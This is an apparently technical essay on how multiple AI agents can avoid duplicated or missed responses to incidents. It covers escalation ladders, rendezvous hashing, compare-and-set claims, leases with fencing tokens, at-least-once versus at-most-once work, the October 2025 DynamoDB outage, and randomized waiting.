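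PagerDuty recommends giving people five minutes to respond at each step. The alert goes to the engineer on call, then to a backup, and after ten minutes to the entire team, a step the company's operations team has reached only once in its history. Ten minutes is a long delay for some services. Google's *Being On-Call* points out that a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months. Two unanswered alerts would use ten of those minutes, while the agents' worst case would use a minute and a half. But the 20 seconds allowed for an announcement is an assumption, and a language model that reasons for several minutes before announcing anything would need time limits about as long as the human ones.

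An agent should therefore announce its response before starting the long work, perhaps automatically when it picks up the alert. But an automatic announcement doesn't prove that the agent is still working. If B announces a response and then crashes, C and A will stay out indefinitely, so the methods in the next section add heartbeats, which are regular messages showing that a responder is still working. If the message channel is broken, B starts at once, C hears nothing and starts 40 seconds later, and A starts 40 seconds after that. In that case, the ladder delays the duplicate responses but doesn't prevent them.

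Escalation ladders for human responders have some features worth copying. Staff at the company PagerDuty must not acknowledge an alert that went to somebody else, and should add a comment instead. An acknowledgement stops the alert from moving on, so one from a bystander could leave nobody working on the incident. *PagerDuty*, a guide for the engineers who run the British government's website, puts a primary engineer first, a secondary engineer next, and then a member of the programme team, who might not be technical but can still find somebody able to fix the site. At the last step, the company PagerDuty calls its entire team, so there is no longer a single responder. That is reasonable after ten minutes of silence, because by then it is more likely that nobody is responding than that too many people will.

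AI agents have begun to appear in escalation policies. PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy* describes an early-access feature that puts an AI agent on call. The agent investigates alongside human responders, "not in place of them", and the policy still alerts people as usual.

### Choosing an owner by calculation

Tables are hard to maintain when there are thousands of possible incidents, or when agents start and stop all day. Instead, each agent can calculate the owner itself, without exchanging messages about the incident. *Rendezvous hashing*, a method from the 1990s for spreading web traffic over servers, does this with a hash function, a formula that always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. When an incident occurs, each agent calculates a score for every agent on its list, including itself, by hashing that agent's name together with the incident's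 identifier. The agent with the highest score owns the incident, and the agent with the second-highest score is the backup.

For a small example, give A, B and C the numbers 17, 29 and 43. An agent's score is its number times the incident's number, divided by 101, keeping only the remainder. For incident 1041, B's score is the remainder of 29 × 1041 = 30,189, which is 91. (Real systems use better hash functions.)

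| Incident | A's score | B's score | C's score | Owner | Owner if B is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 22 | 91 | 20 | B | A |
| 1042 | 39 | 19 | 63 | C | C |
| 1043 | 56 | 48 | 5 | A | A |
| 1044 | 73 | 77 | 48 | B | A |
| 1045 | 90 | 5 | 91 | C | C |
| 1046 | 6 | 34 | 33 | B | C |

If B crashes and the others remove it from their lists, its three incidents go to their backups and nothing else changes. A simpler rule, which divides the incident number by the number of agents and uses the remainder to pick one, can also reassign incidents that belong to working agents. With A, B and C in positions 0, 1 and 2, it gives incident 1041 to A. Once B is gone and C has moved up to position 1, the rule gives 1041 to C, although A is fine and may be halfway through the repair.

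Internet engineers had this problem with routers. When several routers connect a customer's site to a larger network, exactly one has to pass on broadcast traffic, because duplicates can circulate in endless loops. The original standard used the remainder rule. *Framework for Ethernet VPN Designated Forwarder Election Extensibility* (Rabadan, Mohanty and colleagues, 2019) added rendezvous hashing as an alternative. It also describes how the remainder rule shares out work badly. With two routers and only even-numbered networks, one router gets all the work. The new standard settles ties in favour of the lowest address, and if even one router advertises a different method, all of them must go back to the remainder rule.

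Agents with the same scores can still disagree about who owns an incident if their lists differ. Suppose incident 1044 belongs to B. If B has crashed but is still on the lists of A and C, both calculate that B is the owner, and nobody responds. If B is working but missing from A's list, A calculates that it is the owner itself, and both A and B respond. In general, as long as every agent is on its own list, the working agent with the highest score responds unless its list still includes a crashed agent with a higher score, so incidents go unanswered only when crashed agents haven't been removed. Duplicate responses happen only when another agent's list is missing that working agent.

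Lists are most likely to differ just after an agent joins or recovers. *Fast Recovery for EVPN Designated Forwarder Election*, by Brissette, Sajassi and colleagues, gives a timeline for two routers. The recovering router sends an announcement at second 100, then waits until second 103 for announcements from any others before it takes its share of the traffic. The other router gives up that share as soon as the first announcement arrives, so for about three seconds neither router carries it. With a shorter wait, both might carry it at once. The paper proposes putting a switching time in the announcement. Both routers then switch at second 103, with the old one stopping 10 milliseconds early because a brief loss of traffic does less harm than a loop. This requires synchronised clocks. Agents could use the same method and apply the new list only to incidents that begin after the switch, so that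 no agent has to hand over a half-finished repair.

The agents also have to use the same identifier for the same incident. Google notes that one fault sometimes sets off several alerts, and recommends grouping them so that there is about one alert per incident. If the payment fault sets off three alerts with different numbers, the calculation could assign it to three owners. Letting each agent make up its own identifier would be worse, since A might call the fault "payment errors" and B might call it "checkout failure".

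Agents also should not choose their own names. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name without being told to. Two agents with the same name would get the same score for every incident, so both would take responsibility for the same incidents. The software that starts the agents should therefore number them, and an ordinary program should calculate the scores.

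### Working out the division from the scene

A table or formula works only if someone has written the rule beforehand. *Theory of Scene*, the method behind Yuan and colleagues' results with leader and follower labels, is meant to let agents derive the rule from the situation. It addresses a harder problem than the one in the shop, because agents sometimes need to do the same thing. Its test environment, DivvyBench, has both the light targets described earlier, which agents have to divide between them, and heavy targets, which both agents must lift in the same step.

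Role labels alone, random sampling and prediction were all unreliable when the copies had to split up. Even the copies labelled leader and follower revised their choices in the same way after each collision. When agents need to lift together, random sampling does harm because it can send them to different targets. In that situation, they predicted each other with more than 90% accuracy, but they usually succeeded without predicting anything.

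The 27% limit for copies that choose in the same way comes from a short calculation. Suppose two agents choose independently among *K* targets, each picking target *i* with probability $p_i$. They collide with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is smallest when all the targets are equally likely, and is then $1/K$. So the chance that they choose different targets is at most $1 - 1/K$, or 7/8 with eight targets. To collect all eight in four steps, they have to differ with eight, six, four and two targets left:

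$$\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

For *N* agents, the limit on a single step is $\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}(1-n/K)$. If the shop had three separate faults at once and each of the three agents picked one this way, they would cover all three at most 22% of the time.

Theory of Scene avoids the limit by giving the label something to act on. It is a set of instructions added to the prompt, with no training, that asks each agent for two readings before it acts. The role reading decides whether the work overlaps, meaning that any agent could take any part, or whether the roles already divide it. The task reading sorts each target into one of three kinds:

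- joint, if it needs everyone at once, in which case all agents take the first such target in a shared order
- exclusive, if only one agent can use it, in which case the agents split these targets by role
- sequential, if it depends on an earlier step, in which case each agent works on its own stage

In one run with four heavy and four light balls, both agents started with the red ball, the first heavy one on the list. Once the heavy balls were gone, the leader took the orange ball and the follower took the purple one.

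The table shows the share of episodes in which two agents collected all eight targets within ten steps. Each setting had 150 episodes, and all methods received the same role labels.

| Method | Must split up | Must meet | Both in one episode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predicting the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

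The task reading matters most here. Without it, success on episodes with both kinds of target fell to 18%. The method also worked with three other models, with partners built on different models, and with teams of up to five agents.

These figures look better than they would for a live incident, because a collision in DivvyBench wastes only one step, while the first collision in the shop takes down all payments. The agents also had ten steps for a job that takes four. When they had to split up, they still collected nothing on 15.4% of steps under Theory of Scene, and their choices on the first step still overlapped somewhat.

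Yuan and colleagues tested five agents harvesting from a shared pool that regrew each round but collapsed permanently if they took too much. With Theory of Scene, the pool lasted 85% of the 12 rounds on average, compared with 59% for the best alternative. In a longer version, half the runs in one scenario still collapsed by round 12. The agents had usually divided up only the half of the pool they could harvest sustainably, but then in a single round they divided up all of it.

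DivvyBench is also much simpler than a real incident. The targets never change, no agent crashes, and all agents normally see the same list in the same order. When the agents saw the list in different orders, success on mixed episodes fell from 99.3% to between 81% and 83%. Agents reading different logs would presumably disagree more. The main tests used a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with extended reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might do better.

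The agents also have to recognise what counts as one target. The shop has two possible repairs, restarting the service and moving the traffic. Agents that treated these as two exclusive targets would split them by role, and A would restart the service while B moved the traffic, causing the outage. The method would work only if the agents knew that the two repairs conflict. For hazards an operator can foresee, it is safer to put that knowledge in the table.

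### Where fixed roles fail

Operators can't foresee every hazard, and nobody is responsible for one that isn't listed. They usually add a last row for everything else, with its own first responder and backup. But this only helps if somebody notices the hazard, and agents with assigned areas may not look outside them. Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 software projects for security flaws. Agents working independently in assigned sections found 21, while a group of 45 agents that could search anywhere and talk on a forum found 266, using about four times as much computation. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used similar amounts of computation per flaw. Assigning areas had an advantage too, since the group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent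 agents found.

Problems can also arise when an incident falls under more than one row. Suppose B owns payment faults, C owns database faults, and an overloaded database makes payments fail. B sees payment errors and restarts the payment service, while C sees the overloaded database and moves the traffic to the backup. The shop still goes down, even though each row has only one first responder. It can also happen that neither agent acts, because B decides that the database is the cause and leaves the incident to C, while C finds nothing wrong with the database and leaves it to B. PagerDuty tells engineers to pass a problem to another team if it doesn't look like one they are expert in. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle who owns the problem during the handover. A table can reduce the danger by assigning an incident according to its first visible symptom and making that owner keep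 it until another agent accepts it.

An owner may also seem to be working but be unable to act. Rabadan and colleagues describe a router that is running normally but whose connection to one customer was shut down or never set up. The router is still on the list, so the other routers leave the traffic to it, and the traffic is lost. They solve this by taking a router off the list for a network when its connection to that network is down. The equivalent for B would be a regular test that it can still reach and restart the payment service, since a message showing that B is running wouldn't reveal that its permission had expired.

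Backups built on the same model may make the same errors of judgement, a risk that routers don't have. If B concludes from misleading logs that the payment errors are harmless, C and A will probably conclude the same. Having three copies protects against crashes, but protecting against errors of judgement requires replacing one of them with a different model or a person.

Finally, an owner can have too much to do. Google estimates that an incident takes an engineer six hours on average, including the follow-up, and therefore sets a limit of two per 12-hour shift. An overloaded engineer can pass some incidents to the secondary. Agents work faster, but one fault can set off incidents in several rows that belong to the same agent. Rendezvous hashing spreads incidents evenly only in the long run, because it ignores how busy each agent is. If three incidents occur at once and there are three agents,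 all three incidents go to the same agent 11% of the time, and in another 67% of cases one agent gets two and another gets none. The backup ladder won't correct this if the busy agent acknowledges every alert as it arrives, because the idle agent steps in only when an alert goes unacknowledged.

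## Claiming an incident in a shared record

Agents can share the load more evenly if each one claims an incident whenever it is free, instead of waiting to be assigned one. A *claim* is an agent's recorded or announced statement that it is taking an incident. Agents usually make claims in a shared record, such as a database table that every agent can read and change.

A complete claim has six steps. When the shop's payments fail, agent B might go through them like this:

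1. The monitoring software detects the payment errors and opens incident 1041.
2. B asks the record to enter B as the holder of 1041, on condition that the incident has no holder.
3. If the request succeeds, B restarts the payment service. If it fails, B leaves the incident alone.
4. While B works, it keeps renewing the claim.
5. After the restart, B records what it did and whether payments are going through again.
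6. B releases the claim and, if the fault is gone, closes the incident. Otherwise another agent can claim it.

### Claiming in a single operation

Without the condition in step 2, the record would have the same race condition. If the agents checked the record first and wrote to it afterwards, A and B could both see that 1041 has no holder, and B could overwrite A's name a second after A entered it. A would have no reason to check again, so both agents would start a repair.

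The remedy is to make checking and writing a single operation, called *compare-and-set*. An agent sends the record both the entry it expects to find and the entry it wants to put there. The record makes the change only if the expected entry is still in place. The operation is *atomic*, meaning that the record finishes it before starting on another request. If A and B both ask to replace "no holder" with their own names, the first request to arrive succeeds and the other fails, because the entry is no longer "no holder".

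This works even if A and B are identical copies that make the same decision at the same moment, because the order in which their requests arrive distinguishes them. Every agent can therefore try to claim every incident it sees, which results in a few failed requests but doesn't lead several agents to respond to the same incident. It also prevents incidents from going unanswered because each agent expected another to take them.

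The record can fail, and how much effort to put into preventing that depends on how much harm a duplicate response would do. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) recommends a single server if the worst outcome is some repeated work, such as sending a user the same email twice. If the worst outcome could be lost data or the wrong dose of a drug, he recommends keeping the record on several machines that use a consensus algorithm to agree on a single order of events. With a single server, no agent can claim an incident while that server is down, so the agents need a fallback such as the backup ladder.

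### One fault under two names

Compare-and-set stops two agents from holding the same incident, but one fault can open two incidents. Suppose an alert for payment errors opens incident 1041, and another for abandoned checkouts opens incident 1042. Agent A claims 1041 and restarts the service, while agent B claims 1042 and moves the traffic. Together, these actions take the shop down, even though both claims are valid.

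The danger is greater when the agents choose the names. In the compiler project, Carlini's agents claimed a task by creating a text file such as "parse_if_statement.txt". Two agents that described the same bug differently would create two files, and neither would notice a conflict. Carlini doesn't explain why the claims didn't stop 16 agents from all fixing the same kernel bug, but differing names are one possibility.

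It is safer to have an ordinary program name each incident from fixed fields, such as the service, region and type of fault. Every alert about payment errors in Europe then gets the name "payments/europe/errors", however it is worded. If an incident with that name is already open, the program attaches the alert to it instead of opening another.

The operator still has to decide how specific the names should be. If they include the payment method, a fault that affects both cards and bank transfers is recorded as two incidents, and more than one agent may respond to it. If they include only the region, a login failure in Europe gets the same name as a payment failure there, and perhaps no agent deals with the login failure.

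Agents sometimes discover only during a repair that two incidents are connected, for example when an overloaded database is causing payments to fail. They then need a way to merge the incidents. Suppose A discovers that 1041 and 1042 have the same cause. In one atomic operation, A marks 1042 as a duplicate in the record and ends B's claim. A fixed rule, such as always keeping the lower number, prevents A and B from each merging the other's incident into their own. B then stops and reports what it has already done. A waits for that report because B may be halfway through moving the traffic.

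Merging comes too late if the two repairs have already interfered with each other. To guard against that, each agent can also claim the system it is about to change, in this case the payment service, regardless of what it calls the fault.

### How coding agents claim tasks

Teams of coding agents already use shared records. In the compiler project, the record was a folder called "current_tasks" in git, a system that keeps the shared version of a project's code. Each agent worked on its own copy and claimed a task by adding a file to the folder and uploading the change. Git accepts an upload only if it builds on the latest shared version, so if two agents claimed the same task, the later upload failed and that agent had to pick another task. According to course slides from UT Austin, any atomic claim would work, meaning one that checks whether the task is free and takes it in a single step.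 The slides use the command that creates a directory, which fails if the directory already exists.

When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted its claim. Carlini describes no way for a claim to expire. One agent accidentally killed the program that kept it running, and if it held a claim at the time, that claim would have stayed until someone removed it.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which several agents share a task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim a task until that task's dependencies are completed. A lead agent can assign tasks, or an agent that has finished one can claim the next. File locking prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once.

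Most known problems arise after an agent has claimed a task. Agents sometimes forget to mark finished tasks as completed, which blocks every task that depends on them. They may also stop after an error instead of recovering. Anthropic tells users to check whether a stuck task is done and, if so, correct its status, and to start a replacement if an agent has stopped. Agents with different tasks can also overwrite each other's work in the same file, so users should divide up the files too.

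Cursor's early design required agents to lock a shared file before changing it, but they held the lock for too long or did not release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed while holding the lock or tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all.

Lin's team then dropped the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it (a form of compare-and-set). Lin found this simpler and more robust. However, compare-and-set still gives agents no reason to claim the hard tasks that Lin's agents avoided.

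Forgotten locks and unmarked tasks are bookkeeping failures, and ordinary software does bookkeeping more reliably than a language model. The software that runs the agents can take the claim when an agent starts work and release it when the agent stops. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), duplicate work has known engineering fixes, but it is harder to stop agents that keep responding to each other's entries in a shared record without making progress. Anthropic suggests setting a time limit or having one agent decide when the work is finished.

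### Leases and heartbeats

If B crashes while it holds a permanent claim on incident 1041, A and C remain locked out indefinitely. A *lease* is a claim that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. The renewals serve as heartbeats. If the agents in the clinic experiment had held leases on their patients, another agent could have noticed when a colleague stopped answering calls.

In *Leases* (1989), Gray and Cheriton proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer held a lease on a file, nobody could change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashed, a change had to wait only until the lease ran out.

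Renewing leases takes extra messages, but not many. If a computer reads files *R* times a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, each request to the server covers $1+Rt$ reads on average. Gray and Cheriton measured an *R* of 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut these requests to about a tenth of the number needed without leases. The total load on the server was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

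For incidents, the length of the lease matters more than the cost of renewing it. A short lease replaces responders that are slow but still working, and a long one prolongs the gap after a crash. Suppose that in 1,000 incidents the holder crashes 10 times. In others it stalls, perhaps because the model provider is overloaded: for more than 10 seconds in 100 incidents, more than 30 seconds in 20, more than two minutes in 5 and more than ten minutes in 1. Suppose also that the shop loses $100 for every second that nobody is working on the fault, and that a duplicated repair costs $20,000. The costs are in thousands of dollars:

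| Lease | Working responders replaced | Longest gap after a crash | Cost of duplicates | Cost of gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 10 seconds | 2,000 | 10 | 2,010 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 30 seconds | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 2 minutes | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes | 20 | 600 | 620 |

With these made-up figures, two minutes is the best of the four. An operator would need to measure how often its own agents stall and crash.

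If the agent has to send its own heartbeats between steps to renew its lease, a long stretch of reasoning looks the same as a crash. Carlini found that Claude couldn't tell time and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so it might not renew a lease on schedule. A small program running alongside the agent would renew it more reliably on time, but would also keep renewing it for an agent that was repeating itself without making progress. To cover both cases, the program can renew the lease while a separate limit ends the claim if the agent has recorded no progress for, say, ten minutes.

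Leases also depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease is unsafe if the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, because the lease may then expire on the server while the holder is still relying on it. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. A holder should therefore stop relying on the lease a little early. If the record grants a 30-second lease, its reply takes up to 2 seconds to arrive, and the clocks may differ by 1 second, the holder can safely rely on the lease for 27 seconds after it gets the reply.

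Using more servers doesn't remove this dependence. With Redlock, which Kleppmann criticises, an agent requests a lease from five servers and holds it if at least three grant it. Suppose A gets its lease from servers 1, 2 and 3, and then the clock on server 3 jumps forward. A's lease expires there too soon, so B can get a lease from servers 3, 4 and 5, and both agents then hold leases from a majority of the servers. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), replied that operators can prevent such jumps, and that the computers' clocks only need to run at roughly the same speed over short periods. But antirez agreed that the software should switch to a type of clock that can't jump.

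### An agent that wakes up too late

Even with perfect clocks, a lease can't stop an agent that stalls at the wrong moment. Suppose the shop uses 30-second leases, and the record numbers each new claim:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | B claims the incident as claim number 33 |
| 14:02:05 | B checks that its lease is valid, decides to restart the service, and stalls |
| 14:02:30 | B's lease expires |
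| 14:02:35 | C claims the incident as claim number 34 |
| 14:02:50 | C starts moving the traffic |
| 14:03:00 | B wakes up and sends the restart command |

The shop goes down, although B checked its lease and C waited for that lease to expire. Another check just before the restart wouldn't solve the problem, because B could stall between that check and the command. The network can also delay the command. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which data arrived about 90 seconds late, long enough for an agent's lease to expire before its command arrives. The documentation of etcd, a system that offers such leases, also warns that leases alone can't guarantee that only one process acts at a time.

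Kleppmann's solution is a *fencing token*, a number that rises with each new claim, so that a resource can reject commands from an earlier holder. The claim numbers can serve as tokens. Every command includes its sender's number, and the software that controls the payment service stores the highest number it has received. After it receives a command from C with number 34, it rejects B's restart command, which has number 33. This doesn't depend on the clocks, and it works even if B never learns that it lost the claim.

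The shop needs another precaution because separate systems may handle restarting the service and moving the traffic. If C sends its token only to the system that moves traffic, the restart system has received no token higher than 33 and will accept B's command. Kleppmann advises using tokens for every access to a resource, not just for changes. C should therefore start by sending its token to both systems and asking whether an earlier command is still running, since a token can't undo a restart that has already begun.

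Fencing also makes shorter leases practical. Replacing a slow responder still wastes some work, but the late command no longer takes the shop down. If fencing lowers the cost of each replacement from $20,000 to $500, the total cost of a 30-second lease falls from $430,000 to $40,000. A two-minute lease would then cost $122,500, so the best of the four leases becomes 30 seconds instead of two minutes.

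Not every resource can check a token, though. antirez objects that people often use locks to control outside services or even physical objects, and that a resource able to sort out conflicting orders may not need a strict lock. The objection is fair when an agent has to phone a customer or use another company's email service. The operator can put the check in the software that connects the agents to that service, which would stop most late commands but not one that has already passed through.

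antirez also argues that the tokens needn't rise. A new holder could write a random token into the resource, and each later change would go through only if that token was still there. This is compare-and-set again, so the resource still has to do the checking. On the stall itself the two agree: antirez accepts that with any lock that expires, a holder can stall after its last check.

### What a crash leaves unknown

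Suppose B crashes instead of stalling. C sees in the record that B claimed the incident, that the lease has expired and that there is no result. B may have crashed before sending the restart command, or after sending it but before recording the result. If C restarts the service, it may cut off payments that had just begun to go through, but payments may keep failing if it doesn't. An entry made by B before acting wouldn't help, because it would show only that B intended to restart the service, not whether it did.

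C can't rule out both errors from the record alone, and computer scientists have studied each choice as a separate problem. In *Do-All*, every task must get done at least once, as long as at least one process survives. *Performing work efficiently in the presence of faults*, by Dwork, Halpern and Waarts, gives the example of checking that a set of valves is closed before adding fuel to a nuclear reactor. Checking a valve twice does no harm, but skipping one might. The paper allows only idempotent tasks, because a process that takes over from another has to repeat any task the first may have finished without reporting.

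Let there be *n* tasks and *t* processes. Up to $t-1$ processes can crash, each just after finishing a task and before reporting it, so even a method that wastes as little work as possible may have to perform $n+t-1$ tasks. Keeping repetition that low takes a lot of communication. As *Doing-it-All with Bounded Work and Communication* (2014) explains, processes that communicate by messages can learn that a task is complete only by performing it or by receiving a message about it. Here are the worst cases for 1,000 tasks and 100 processes:

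| Method | Tasks performed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Every process does every task | 100,000 | 0 |
| One process works at a time and reports each task to everyone | 1,099 | almost 100,000 |
| First protocol of Dwork and colleagues | at most 3,000 | at most 9,000 |

The protocol saves messages by having the working process report often to a few processes and rarely to all of them. It divides the 100 processes into ten groups of ten, and only one process works at a time. That process reports to its own group after every 10 tasks and to everyone after every 100. If it crashes, the next process waits for its deadline and then continues from the last report it received. Process *j* may start only after $j(n+3t)$ rounds, so each place in the queue adds 1,300 rounds to the wait. In general, the processes perform at most $3\max(n,t)$ tasks and send at most $9t\sqrt{t}$ messages.

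Dwork and colleagues note that if processes can record finished work in shared memory, a simple method keeps the total number of tasks performed, reads and writes roughly proportional to $n+t$, where $n$ is the number of tasks and $t$ is the number of processes. This is a good reason to use a shared record rather than messages when there are many agents, as long as the record stays available.

The opposite choice is *at-most-once*, in which no task may be done twice but some may never get done. In *At-Most-Once Semantics in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, Kentros, Kiayias and colleagues (2009) proved that if *f* processes crash, no algorithm can guarantee that more than $n-f$ of the *n* tasks get done. Each crash can leave it unclear whether the process had done its current task, and the other processes then have to skip that task. The paper gives algorithms that reach this limit for two processes.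 Its algorithm for larger groups falls short of the limit, but for a given number of processes, the share of tasks it loses approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

So if two of three agents crash while working through 1,000 tasks, the survivor may have to repeat two tasks under Do-All, or leave at least two undone in the worst case under at-most-once. The better rule depends on the action. Reporting a fire calls for at-least-once, while giving a strong painkiller calls for at-most-once. Operators can store the rule with each type of action, so that C can determine whether to repeat an uncertain step or leave it for a person to check.

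A system can do every task exactly once if the action and its record are in a single transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), this is complex to build, and the usual recommendation is to deliver each task at least once and make repeats harmless. A transaction could cover a change to a row in the same database as the claim, but not the restart of a separate payment service.

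C may still find out what happened by looking outside the record. If the payment service started running a minute ago, B's restart went through. If it has been running for a week, B's command hasn't taken effect, though it could still be on its way. C should therefore present its own token to the service before checking, so that the service will reject B's command if it arrives later. Checking doesn't work for actions that leave no trace C can see.

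### The cloud outage, step by step

In the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, one of three copies of a program overwrote a new plan for the service's addresses with an old one. A clean-up then deleted the old plan while it was in use. AWS's report is detailed enough to show where each safeguard would have helped.

The copies did not use claims. Each updated a long list of addresses one at a time, using a transaction for each. If a copy found another already updating an address, it waited and tried again. The transactions ensured that no address ended up with a mixture of two plans. But each copy checked only once, before its first update, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Because this check was not part of each transaction, the plan could become outdated during the updates and retries that followed.

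The clean-up selected plans for deletion by age, without checking whether any address still used them. Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies from applying another plan.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One copy was still working long after another had moved on | Lease | Not enough alone, because a slow copy can continue after its lease expires |
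| The check was out of date when the copy made its update | Compare-and-set | Each update fails if a newer plan is in force |
| The old plan replaced the new one | Fencing token | The address system refuses a plan with a lower number |
| The clean-up deleted a plan in use | Conditional deletion | The deletion fails if any address uses the plan |
| No copy could repair the damage | Manual override | An engineer restores the addresses |

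Either compare-and-set or a fencing token would have kept the new plan in place, so the clean-up would have deleted only unneeded plans. AWS doesn't specify which fix it chose. It turned the automation off worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning it back on.

The manual repair was slow partly because AWS's own tools depended on the broken service. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later. By 1:15 a.m. they had restored some of the internal tools they needed, and by 2:25 a.m. all the addresses were back.

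Leases then caused a second failure. Another AWS system, which manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines, holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes. Renewing a lease required DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage, although the servers were healthy. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

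When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew the leases on all these servers. There were so many servers that leases timed out before the system could finish setting them up. The timeouts added new attempts to the queue, and the system stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system to clear the queue. By 5:28, three hours after the original fault was fixed, every server had a lease again.

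A record of incident claims could fail in the same way. If it is down for longer than one lease, every responder has to stop, including those in the middle of a repair, and they may all try to reclaim their incidents as soon as it returns. Staggering these attempts would reduce the rush. The record also has to honour any leases that were still valid when it went down. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest method, a restarted server waits for the length of the longest lease it has granted before it allows any changes. With two-minute leases, any incident whose responder had crashed would go unattended for two more minutes.

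## Announcing, bidding and waiting without a shared record

Agents can't claim an incident in a shared record when that record is down, and agents with different owners may not have a shared record at all. They can still send each other messages, but these can get lost or arrive late. An agent that hears nothing can't tell whether a message went missing or the sender has crashed.

### Why messages never make both sides certain

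Suppose B is handling the payment fault and tries to hand it over to C. B should stop only if C starts, and C should start only if B stops. Otherwise, either both agents work on the fault or neither does.

This is a version of the *two generals problem*. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) traces the problem to work by Jim Gray in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If one general proposes an attack at dawn, he can't be sure the other will join him until an acknowledgement comes back. The other general can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, so he needs an acknowledgement of that, and so on.

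No number of messages is enough. If any plan worked, there would be one that needed the fewest delivered messages. In that plan, the general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other must attack even if it didn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. A plan with no messages can't work either, because the second general would never hear of the attack.

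Halpern and Moses show that the generals would need *common knowledge* of the attack, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on indefinitely. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. Computers can have common knowledge of a rule built into all of them beforehand, much as all drivers know what a red light means. Computers that rely on the same shared memory can have it too. Roles fixed in advance and claims in a shared record can therefore settle things that messages can't.

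Agents that coordinate only by sending messages must choose which mistake to risk. Suppose agent B offers an incident to agent C. If B keeps working until it hears that C has accepted, both will keep working if the acceptance is lost. If B stops as soon as it sends the offer, nobody will be working if the offer is lost. Sending several copies of each message makes either mistake less likely. If the network loses 1% of messages independently, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in a million, but a network failure would probably block all three.

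Agents that insist on certainty before acting can leave an incident with no responder. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how two language model agents can hand a task back and forth indefinitely, each waiting for the other to confirm.

### Random waiting

Identical agents can use chance to choose a responder. Floyd, Jacobson and colleagues (1997), in *A Reliable Multicast Framework for Light-weight Sessions and Application Level Framing*, used this approach for groups of computers that all receive the same data. Their method, Scalable Reliable Multicast, grew out of a shared whiteboard program used in sessions of up to a few hundred people. When the network dropped part of a drawing, many computers could miss it at once. If they all asked for it immediately, their requests would flood the network, so each computer waits for a random time before asking.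 The first to finish waiting sends its request to the whole group, and the others receive it and hold back their own.

In the shop, each agent would draw a random delay between 0 and *W* seconds. The agent whose delay ends first announces that it is responding, and agents that read the announcement before their own delays end do not respond. Let *d* be the announcement lag, the time from one agent's decision to act until the others have read its announcement. Any agent whose delay ends less than *d* seconds after the first one's will also act.

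If the shortest delay is *t*, there is a single responder only when every other delay is longer than $t+d$. Adding up the chances for every possible *t* gives

$$\int_0^{W-d}\frac{n}{W}\left(1-\frac{t+d}{W}\right)^{n-1}dt=\left(1-\frac{d}{W}\right)^n$$

so two or more agents act with probability $1-(1-d/W)^n$. On average, the shortest delay is $W/(n+1)$.

| Agents | Longest delay | Average wait for a response | Several act, 1-second lag | 5-second lag | 20-second lag |
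|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 minute | 15 seconds | 5% | 23% | 70% |
| 10 | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 15% | 58% | 98% |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 55 seconds | 2% | 8% | 29% |

With a one-second lag and a maximum delay of one minute, exactly one of ten agents responds 85% of the time, compared with 39% when each acts with a fixed probability and they don't communicate. At least one agent always responds, as long as one is working. But with a 20-second lag, several agents almost always respond. Reducing the chance that more than one of the ten responds to 1% requires an average wait of about 90 lags, which is a minute and a half if the lag is one second and half an hour if it is 20 seconds.

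Language model agents are often slow to react to messages. If an agent reads its messages only between steps, and a step takes 20 seconds, an announcement delivered in a tenth of a second can go unread for 20 seconds. An ordinary program should therefore run the timer, listen for announcements, and wake the agent only if the timer expires before an announcement arrives.

The program should also draw the random number, because copies of a model may make choices that are too similar. In a writing workshop run by Anthropic, several agents across more than one run called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", even though they had no guidance on subject matter.

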